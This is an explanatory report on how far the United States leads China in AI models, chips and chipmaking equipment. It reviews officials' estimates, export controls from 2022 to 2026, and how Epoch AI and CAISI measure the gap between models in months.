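# How far ahead of China the United States is in AI models, chips and chipmaking equipment

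## The technology stack and the claims made about each layer

American officials, executives and analysts often express the United States' lead over China in artificial intelligence as a length of time. They commonly put it at about six months for AI models (the programs behind chatbots and software agents), one to two years and sometimes more for AI chips, and about five years for the machines that make chips. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, give the six-month figure for models as the general estimate of Western experts.

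The first two figures spread in 2025, in good part through David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and a reader can follow them from speech to speech. The five-year figure has no such trail. Other well-placed people give numbers that sit nowhere near any of the three. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind, according to PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*. A year later an executive at the German optics maker Zeiss thought 15 years a reasonable assumption for the most advanced chipmaking machines. (The chip industry's own phrase "lead time" is a different thing altogether: it normally means the wait between order and delivery.)

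### From machines to models

People in the industry call the chain of production behind AI the technology stack. Factories use machines to make chips, and the chips provide the computing capacity, known as compute, to train and run the models.

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery inside a chip factory. Lithography machines use light to print the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, deposition machines lay down thin films, etching machines cut the pattern into those films, and inspection machines detect defects. The most advanced chips need lithography with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns.

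Chip factories turn blank wafers into finished chips. Few companies that design AI chips own a factory. Nvidia designs its chips and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. In China, Huawei relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in much the same way. Other factories specialise in memory, including the stacked high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

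Accelerators are the chips that do AI's calculations. Developers train a model by running thousands of them together for weeks or months, then need more to serve users. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the next one. Huawei's series is called Ascend.

| Layer | Main firms in the United States and allied countries | Main firms in China |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric (Japan) | Naura, AMEC; SMEE and Yuliangsheng for lithography |
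| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea); Intel, Micron (United States) | SMIC; YMTC and CXMT for memory |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI |

The dependence between layers directly affects Chinese model builders. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese firm could well lead the world in AI within three to five years. According to iTnews' *China is closing in on US technology lead despite constraints*, the main bottlenecks Yao named were the software ecosystem and production capacity, "including lithography machines", which are three layers below the models Yao works on.

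Model developers in China can also use foreign chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, which is part of why the gap in models can be shorter than the gap in chips. Equipment, chips and models are also only part of a larger economy. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, counts eight layers, from raw materials and energy to devices and applications. China has a chokehold on some of the added layers, such as magnets and batteries. Rhodium argues that the usual focus on chips, cloud computing and models "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". The three familiar figures all come from within that narrower focus.

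### How much of the lead is American

Much of the lead in tools and manufacturing belongs to allies of the United States. ASML is Dutch, its exclusive supplier of EUV optics is German, TSMC is Taiwanese and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA give the United States a large share of the equipment business, but no American firm makes the lithography machines needed for Nvidia's chips, which TSMC manufactures. Rhodium therefore compares China with a bloc of the G7 countries and partners such as Taiwan and South Korea, and finds that even apparent American advantages often depend on the whole bloc.

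American law applies to some of these foreign firms. Washington can restrict the sale of ASML's machines because they contain components of US origin, according to Zafar's *Goldman Sachs*, an article on that bank's estimates. The United States bars ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China and requires licences for several of the better immersion DUV models, according to Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. The restrictions also cover maintenance. Advanced tools typically need servicing at least every six months, and SMIC cannot get it for processes of 14 to 16 nanometres and below, according to *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies.

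A lead that relies on export controls lasts only as long as several governments and many companies cooperate. Despite the controls, China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of such machines, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview with a researcher who wants Congress to stop the trade. Toolmakers have strong reasons to resist further limits. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from 45% to 31% in a year, and the company expected it to fall further (Fortune, 2025). In 2023, the head of Japan's Kokusai Electric told Bloomberg that China could soon supply just under half of the company's revenue, as it built factories for older kinds of chip that the controls did not cover (Fortune, 2023).

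### Three to six months, then six to nine

In the first weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025, Sacks was already saying that China was three to six months behind. He reasoned that R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out some four months earlier, so China was about that far behind. He gave this account in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. His estimate is based on one pair of models and measures how old the American model was when the Chinese one matched it.

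In a widely repeated remark at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 10 June 2025, Sacks said China was not "years and years behind us" and added, "Maybe they're 3-6 months." He warned in the same speech that too much regulation at home could damage American innovation, according to Alper's (2025) Reuters report, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind* reports that he also played down chip smuggling because the hardware consists of racks eight feet tall weighing two tons. Because "AI" could mean the whole stack, the White House then clarified that Sacks had meant models and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind. TrendForce's *Trump’s AI Czar*, a summary of the Reuters and Bloomberg reports, includes this clarification, which is the nearest thing to an official statement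 giving the gaps in both models and chips.

A year later, Sacks gave a larger number. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he told a Fox Business programme in June 2026, while arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came first in a ranking of models for web design code. Sacks, by now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called its scores "at or near the frontier" and again blamed American regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. The stated lead had gone from three to six months, to six to nine, to close to nothing on some tests, and his advice was the same each time.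 That doesn't make the figures wrong, but Sacks offered them as reasons for a policy, without a method that anyone could check.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, put the American lead over China in AI at six months, and Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American model six to 18 months after its release. PolitiFact collected all three statements. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cited an average lag of seven months from the research organisation Epoch AI, which was the closest thing to a measurement available at the time. In April 2026, Chan, a witness before a House committee on China, put the lead at "several months or more".

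By late 2026 the newest estimates pointed in opposite directions. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from the Chinese state press, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described Chinese models falling up to nine months behind under pressure from chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs. The two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, because one is a difference in test scores and the other is a length of time.

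### Two years, for chip design

The week after the June 2025 speech, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that China was at most two years behind in semiconductor design. TechSpot gives the wording as one and a half to two years. That estimate leaves out factories and chipmaking equipment. Huawei may design a chip that compares well with a slightly older Nvidia product and still struggle to have it made in quantity, and TechSpot also noted Huawei's difficulty in producing high-end chips. The White House had earlier said that Chinese chips "lag" by one to two years, without distinguishing as clearly between design and manufacturing.

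Sacks did not want the best American chips to go to China, but he objected to a Biden-era plan to require licenses for sales to most other countries as well, arguing that buyers whom Washington turned away would go to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* sets out his case and includes Huang's view from the same week that Nvidia was "a generation ahead". Huang, who wanted to sell more in China, also warned that Huawei would cover the market if American firms stayed out. In a podcast interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that November (StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026) has a machine transcript), Sacks called the question of what to sell China "nuanced" and that of selling to everyone else easy.

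People who favour strict controls tend to cite longer gaps. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, a speaker said that China had no plans to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 for two years, and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. Both camps have reason to pick the comparison that suits them, because a small gap in design supports the claim that controls have failed, while a large gap in what China can produce supports keeping them.

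### The five-year figure

No primary source for the five-year figure on equipment has turned up. An official may well have said it in an interview in 2025 or 2026, but neither the June 2025 White House clarification nor Sacks's remarks on chip design that month included a figure for chipmaking tools.

There are two similar statements, both about chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a speaker predicts that China will not make a chip as good as the H100 until the last quarter of 2027, when it will be "five years behind". In March 2026 Lee Haiming, an executive at a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, said that China lagged five to ten years in chips for cars and data centres, Tom's Hardware reported. Either could have been mistakenly repeated as a claim about chipmaking tools, though there is no evidence that this happened.

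Named people who estimate the equipment gap usually give a much larger number, and they are referring to lithography. Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor division, gave the 15-year estimate for EUV in September 2026, the same week that UBS analysts said at least a decade. He still opposed wider controls, arguing that they speed up Chinese innovation. ASML's chief executive has said 10 to 15 years (Shilov, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*), and Goldman Sachs put Chinese lithography firms at least 20 years behind. Zeiss and ASML know the machines well, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them.

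Five years makes more sense as a rough average across all tools than as a figure for lithography, since Chinese firms are far stronger in etching and deposition. But CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that China was seriously weak in almost every class of equipment, and weakest in lithography, measurement and inspection. In March 2026 senior figures at SMIC, YMTC and Naura described the domestic equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*.

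### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States introduced its current export controls in October 2022 and has since tightened, loosened and tightened them again. China has at times refused chips that the United States was willing to sell.

- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced accelerators and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Ostrovsky dates the limits on chips to 2023, but the 2022 rule already covered them.
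- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands brought in licence requirements of their own for advanced tools. In October Washington extended its chip limits to the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first rule. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.
- December 2024: Washington added high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment to the list.
- January to May 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for high-end chips across most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it days before it took effect.
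- April to July 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again. Sacks called it a "deprecated chip" and said that the point was to take market share from Huawei, as Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, noted. Beijing opened a security investigation that amounted to an import ban, the South China Morning Post reported.
- December 2025 to January 2026: Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200, and a rule followed on 13 January. It could have covered 890,000 chips, by an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that Ostrovsky cites, more than twice what Chinese manufacturers were likely to make in 2026. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips. Sacks had already complained in December that China was "rejecting our chips", in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing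 US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese users who reach advanced chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments of Hopper chips such as the H200 had by then halted, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, another Chinese state outlet.

Enforcement had meanwhile become a public dispute. Huang testified to Congress in early December 2026 that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, while *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total leak of restricted chips at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by electrical power. Two bills were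 pending. RASA deals with remote access, and the MATCH Act would restrict the export and servicing of immersion DUV machines, the most advanced lithography tools China can still buy.

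## What it means to be months or years ahead

David Sacks's first figure for models, the time between o1 and R1, measured how long ago the United States had reached the level that China had now matched. People also use "lead" to mean the time China will need to reach today's American level, a difference in test scores, the number of chip or process generations between two companies, or how much more one country produces. These quantities can move in opposite directions, and speakers rarely specify which one they mean.

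### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the level the follower has reached now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the level the leader has now. If U(t) is the leader's level at time t and C(t) the follower's, then:

Backward-looking gap at time t = t − (the last time s at which U(s) ≤ C(t))

Forward-looking gap at time t = the smallest d for which C(t + d) ≥ U(t)

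The backward formula needs only past records of the leader's and follower's levels, while the forward formula needs a forecast of the follower's progress. Sicherl (1999) made the same distinction, between "ex post" and "ex ante" distances in time, in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, a study of how far Slovenia trailed richer countries in Internet use.

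The same percentage gap can correspond to different gaps in months. Suppose the leader scores 124 on an index and has been gaining 2 points a month, while the follower scores 112, a gap of about 10%. The leader was at 112 six months ago, so the follower is 6 months behind, measured backward. If the follower gains only 1 point a month, it will need 12 months to reach 124. If the leader had been gaining 4 points a month, it would have passed 112 only three months ago, and the same 12 points would be a 3-month gap.

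| Leader's gain per month | Follower's gain per month | Percentage gap | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap | Follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | about 10% | 6 months | 12 months | never |
| 4 points | 1 point | about 10% | 3 months | 12 months | never |
| 2 points | 3 points | about 10% | 6 months | 4 months | after 12 months |

If both sides progress steadily, the backward gap is the difference in points divided by the leader's speed, and the forward gap is the same difference divided by the follower's speed. Neither gap is the time the follower needs to overtake the leader. In the last row, the follower reaches 124 after four months, but by then the leader is at 132, and the follower doesn't catch up until both are at 148. In the first row, the follower takes a year to reach 124. By then the leader is at 148 and the backward gap has doubled from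 6 months to 12, so a country that is "six months behind" can be falling further behind.

A country can catch up in fewer years than it is behind. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) dates when the United States last had the output per head that other countries had in 2000. China's matched the American level of 1894, a lag of 106 years, but China did not necessarily need another 106 years to reach the American level of 2000. Ireland went from 56 years behind in 1950 to 13 years behind in 2000, making in 50 years the gains that took the United States 93 years, from 1894 to 1987. Taiwan cut its lag by more than 106 years over the same period.

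A further complication with AI models is that a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on an index that combines many tests. The gap is 5.3 months counting from the older American model and 4.4 counting from the newer one. The formula above gives the shorter figure, since American models were "no higher" than Kimi K3 until the day GPT-5.4 Pro came out. Epoch AI applies much the same rule to every day since 2023, with a small tolerance for near-equal scores. The alternative is to fit a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measure the gap between the lines, which gave scaling01 6.1 months.

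To measure the forward gap, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend until it reached the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model. The trend reached that score in March 2027, and the post gives the gap as 11 months, counting from Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026. The forward formula requires counting from Kimi K3's release in July, which leaves less than eight months. The gap falls to a little over five months, about the same as the backward gap, if Moonshot or its rival Zhipu AI keeps to its own steeper trend. So the choice of starting date accounts for much of the apparent difference between the two measures here.

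### Points, generations and quantities

A leader's advantage in scores can shrink while its lead in time grows. In 1996 Finland had 8.8 times as many Internet hosts per head as Slovenia and was about three years ahead. Slovenia's growth then slowed. When Sicherl extended the recent growth rates to the end of 2000, the ratio fell to 6.6 but Finland's lead grew to six years. If a follower barely improves, it falls almost a year further behind each year, whatever happens to the ratio.

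Tests with a maximum score produce the same effect more systematically. If a follower stays exactly six months behind as both models approach 100% on a test, the difference in their scores shrinks towards zero while the time gap stays the same. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that scores can converge even if one developer's spending on training compute grows exponentially and the other's stays flat, provided both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually closes. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate.

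Which kind of measure is better depends partly on what matters to the user. Improving from 98% to 99% on a test adds only one point but halves the errors, which Fogelson and colleagues estimate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute under a standard scaling law. Someone who needs a task done acceptably will soon see little difference between the two models, but someone who needs an agent to work unattended for as long as possible may keep seeing one indefinitely. The paper is about rich and poor developers, not countries, but its warning applies directly to the 3 percent gap that China Daily reported.

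A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. According to scaling01, the length of software task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a model six months behind manages tasks about a third as long. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. On that scale, GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. Giving the gap in both time and ability avoids the problem. Epoch AI, for example, reports that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones in 2026 by four months, or 8 points on its index.

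The chip industry more often counts in generations. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology with a name in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 2 nm, though the names no longer match any physical length. A factory working at 7 nm is three nodes behind one working at 2 nm, with 5 nm and 3 nm in between. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* page lists the NXE:3400C for 7 and 5 nm, the NXE:3600D for 5 and 3 nm, and the NXE:3800E for 2 nm, so the same gap is two generations of machine. Converting either count into years requires the date of each generation, because generations arrive at uneven intervals. A follower may also skip one.

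A lead measured in months or years leaves out how many chips each country has. The 890,000 H200s that Washington's January 2026 rule could have let into China can't be converted into months. Benchmarks also leave out quantity, because they test one copy of a model. scaling01 points out that two countries with equally good models would be in very different positions if one had a million of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips and the other had only older, slower Hopper chips, because the first could run far more copies and run them faster.

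### When a country "has" a technology

All these measures assume that a country reached a given level on a particular date. A chipmaking machine has several possible dates. ASML assigned a small team to develop a prototype EUV system in 2001, according to its *Making EUV*. It shipped the first prototypes in 2006 to research centres in Belgium and New York State. Researchers in New York used theirs to make the first full-field test chips in 2008, and ASML shipped a pre-production machine in 2010. EUV did not enter high-volume chip manufacturing until 2019, a milestone ASML celebrated in *A 20-year dream becomes reality*.

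Much of the time between the first and last of these dates went into making the machines faster. According to an ASML roadmap (Stoeldraijer, 2009), the 2006 demonstration tool processed 5 wafers an hour, the 2010 machine was expected to process 60, and its successor 125. Running nonstop, the demonstration tool would process 120 wafers a day and the successor 3,000. A rate of 120 wafers a day is enough for research but too low for a chip factory to recover the cost of the machine.

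If a rival unveiled its first EUV prototype in 2026, it would be 20 years behind ASML's first prototypes and seven years behind the start of high-volume production in 2019. The seven-year figure compares one company's prototype with another's finished product. Neither figure is a forecast of how long the rival would take to reach mass production. ASML took 13 years to get from prototype to mass production, and it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. A rival might go faster because it knows that the method works, or slower because it cannot buy the same parts. Meanwhile, ASML is taking its next product through the same stages. An ASML executive said in February 2026 that the company's $400 million next-generation machine was ready for high-volume use, according to Reuters' *ASML Unveils Ultra-Efficient EUV Chipmaking Lithography Tools* (2026).

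Profitable mass production can come later still. A factory can make chips in volume and lose money on each one because its machines are slow or its yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) is low. A company would normally drop such a product, but a government that wants the chips can cover the losses for years. The start of mass production is therefore the date that matters for whether China can supply its own AI developers, while the start of profitable production matters for whether Chinese firms can take customers from Nvidia or ASML abroad.

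Models go through these stages much faster, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and the company launched it six weeks later, on 7 April, though scaling01 notes that the February version may have been different. Six weeks is more than a quarter of a five-month gap. A speaker at a Chinese AI event, quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, argued that the gap may be widening, because American companies keep their strongest models to themselves and benchmarks cover only released ones. Chinese companies also finish models some time before they release them. Outsiders don't know either delay well enough to correct for it.

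### Whether one number can describe a layer

Governments need a summary of the gap to decide what to restrict and what to fund. President Trump's AI Action Plan tasks CAISI with assessing the state of international AI competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Ministers would struggle to act on separate results from 16 benchmarks across 35 models. Everybody understands years and months, which was Sicherl's main argument for using them. A time lag also does not depend on the units of the thing measured, as Comin and colleagues point out, so it can be compared across technologies as different as cars and telephones, or language models and lithography machines.

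Comparing time gaps across fields can mislead. In 1997 Italy was 18.3 years ahead of Slovenia in output per head but 1.6 years behind it in Internet hosts. Sicherl observed that time gaps tend to be smaller in fields that move quickly. If the gap is months in AI models and years in chipmaking machines, that partly reflects how fast each field moves.

A single number is hardest to justify when the gap varies widely within a layer, as it does for models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one competition set and 96% each on another. But it scored 32% against 71% on difficult cybersecurity challenges, and 46% against 79% on a test of abstract reasoning. The eight-month figure averages over these differences. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the same model looked about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own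 tests before seeing any results.

Surveys of experts have the same weakness. Chinascope reported that South Korea's official assessment for 2024 put South Korea 2.8 years behind the United States, and China 2.1 years behind overall and 1.4 years behind in 50 technologies that Seoul considers strategic. A separate survey of 2,722 experts on industrial technology, covered in Asia Business Daily's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US*, put South Korea 0.9 years behind in 2023. The figures differ because the two exercises covered different fields and asked different people.

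A single number also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate. The 90% range for scaling01's estimate of 11 months was 8.7 to 14.4 months, and that range treated the estimated score of Mythos Preview as exact. Sometimes the evidence supports only a minimum. Comin and colleagues could say only that China in 1970 was "more than 150 years" behind, because their American figures began in 1820, at a level China had not yet reached. Most people who have to brief a decision-maker end up simplifying anyway. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that no single metric can meaningfully capture the contest between the two countries, but it still offers a one-page scorecard, which it concedes is a simplification.

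A single figure is easier to defend for models than for equipment. The same model is run on every test, so an average describes a real model, provided that it comes with a date, a range and the direction of measurement. A chip factory needs every kind of machine. If a country were three years behind in etching and 15 in lithography, the average would be nine, but no factory would be nine years behind. A factory with only domestic machines would print its patterns the way the leader did 15 years ago, while one that could import its lithography machines might be only three years behind.

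## How the gap between models is measured

Measuring the gap in months requires a single score for every model, on a scale that still works after several years. Individual benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) don't provide this, because the best models score close to 100% on them within a few years, and older models have often never taken the harder tests that replace them. Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, both address this with item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

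### From 41 benchmarks to one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch gathers whatever scores exist for each model. It then estimates three sets of numbers from the whole collection at once: a capability for each model, a difficulty for each benchmark and a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

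Expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models close to 145 but tells us very little about the rest, while WeirdML is less precise but useful over a wider range.

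Models can be placed on a single scale because the tests they take overlap. If an old model took tests A and B, and a new model took tests B and C, their results on B show how far apart the two models are, which in turn shows how much harder C is than A. With dozens of benchmarks and many models, these overlaps make it possible to compare models from 2023 with models from 2026, even where no single test covers both.

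Epoch fits all the numbers together with Bayesian statistics, which gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. The fit allows for noise in the test scores, and assumes less of it for scores near 0 or 100%. It uses only test scores, not a model's release date, its maker or the computing power behind it, so nothing in the procedure directly favours one country's models.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so the size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. One point therefore equals a little under four weeks of progress at the frontier. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10%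 and 90%, so a new model can be missing from the index until enough people have tested it.

Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, and members of its safety team helped write it. The index ranks Google's own models, but Epoch holds full rights over it and publishes the code, so outsiders can rerun the statistical fit to check for bias.

### From scores to months

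To compare countries, Epoch AI lists the models that were their country's best when they came out. It leaves out the first model from each country, because the earliest models in its data were probably not at the true frontier. For every day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last time the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within 1 point of each other as equal.

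In Epoch's data for December 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max narrowly had the top Chinese score, at 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 146.8. It was the first American model to beat Qwen3-Max by more than the tolerance, with a lead of 1.5 points. On 16 December 2025 the gap was therefore eight months, and it would grow by a day each day until a better Chinese model came out. A chart of the gap rises steadily, then drops when a strong Chinese model arrives.

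Over the whole period, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. American companies made every model that topped the index in that time.

The average gap is more reliable than the gap on any one day. Epoch's 90% interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the scores of o3 and every later American leader before Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If Epoch had set the tolerance at 1.5 points instead of 1, Qwen3-Max would have counted as equal to o3, and the gap in December would have been more than a month shorter. Scores also change retroactively, because each new batch of test results changes the fit for every model. In Epoch's mid-2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 had risen from 144.6 to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3. The two are now within a point of each other,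 so under the same rule China now counts as having matched o3 on 1 December 2025.

The mid-2026 scores also give a rough check on whether the seven-month average still held. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had clearly passed that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day of its release. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the difference in points to almost eight but did not change the five-month gap, which is measured back to Gemini 3 Pro's release.

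### Why open against closed gives a smaller number

Epoch also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and journalists and officials can easily mistake that figure for the gap between the United States and China. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so Epoch says the two gaps are very similar, though they differ in length.

| Comparison | Period | What counts as catching up | Average gap |
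|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | Within 1 point | 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | No statistically significant difference | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of statistical reruns | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | Strictly higher score | 6 months |

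One reason is that some open-weight models are American. In the October 2025 study that estimated a three-month gap, Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In the weeks between the Llama and o1-mini releases, the gap between open and closed models was zero, but Chinese models were still well behind.

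The Llama case also shows how the rule for catching up affects the measured gap. Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. The rule Epoch used for countries would have counted this difference as a gap, but the open-weight study treated the models as equal because the difference was not statistically significant. The October estimate was imprecise, with an average of 3.5 months and a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

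For 2026 Epoch replaced the significance test with a more explicit one. It redrew its benchmark results at random many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least one rerun in 20. This rule is generous to open-weight models, which can lose 19 reruns in 20 and still pass. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the gap grew from four months to six. The gap is similar when measured in points. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Under the same rules, the two comparisons therefore differ much less than the figures of "three months" and "seven months" do.

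The figures also cover different periods. The seven-month average includes the long wait for a Chinese model to beat GPT-4, while the 2026 figure covers only five months.

Epoch's latest estimate covers only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a specialised index keeps the benchmark difficulties estimated for the general index but re-estimates each model's score from the tests in one field. The cyber index also adds security benchmarks that the general index does not use. A model can easily be six months behind on one index and four or eight months behind on the other.

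### CAISI's method

CAISI only recently began publishing the gap as a length of time. Its December 2025 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking listed results test by test, with no overall measure of the gap, and said that the model "still lags behind leading U.S. models". Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% to GPT-5's 92% on one mathematics test, but 40% to GPT-5's 74% on a hacking test.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, uses a combined score. CAISI calculates it with a simpler version of item response theory than Epoch's, applied to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ). The formula has no slope parameter, so every task separates models equally sharply. If every task counted the same, a benchmark with 500 tasks would far outweigh one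 with 30, so CAISI gives each benchmark equal weight within its field and each field equal weight in the total. The fields in the May evaluation were cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI then converts θ to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten (odds of 1 to 9), GPT-5.5 should solve it roughly six times in ten (odds of about 14 to 9). CAISI gives each score an error of 28 points, which puts the multiple between about 11 and 18.

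The odds of 14 to 1 apply to a single task of a given difficulty. A benchmark mixes such tasks with easy ones that both models solve and hard ones that neither solves, which brings the two models' average scores closer together. The test results in the table therefore imply smaller odds. The largest difference, 32% against 71% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, implies odds of only about 5 to 1.

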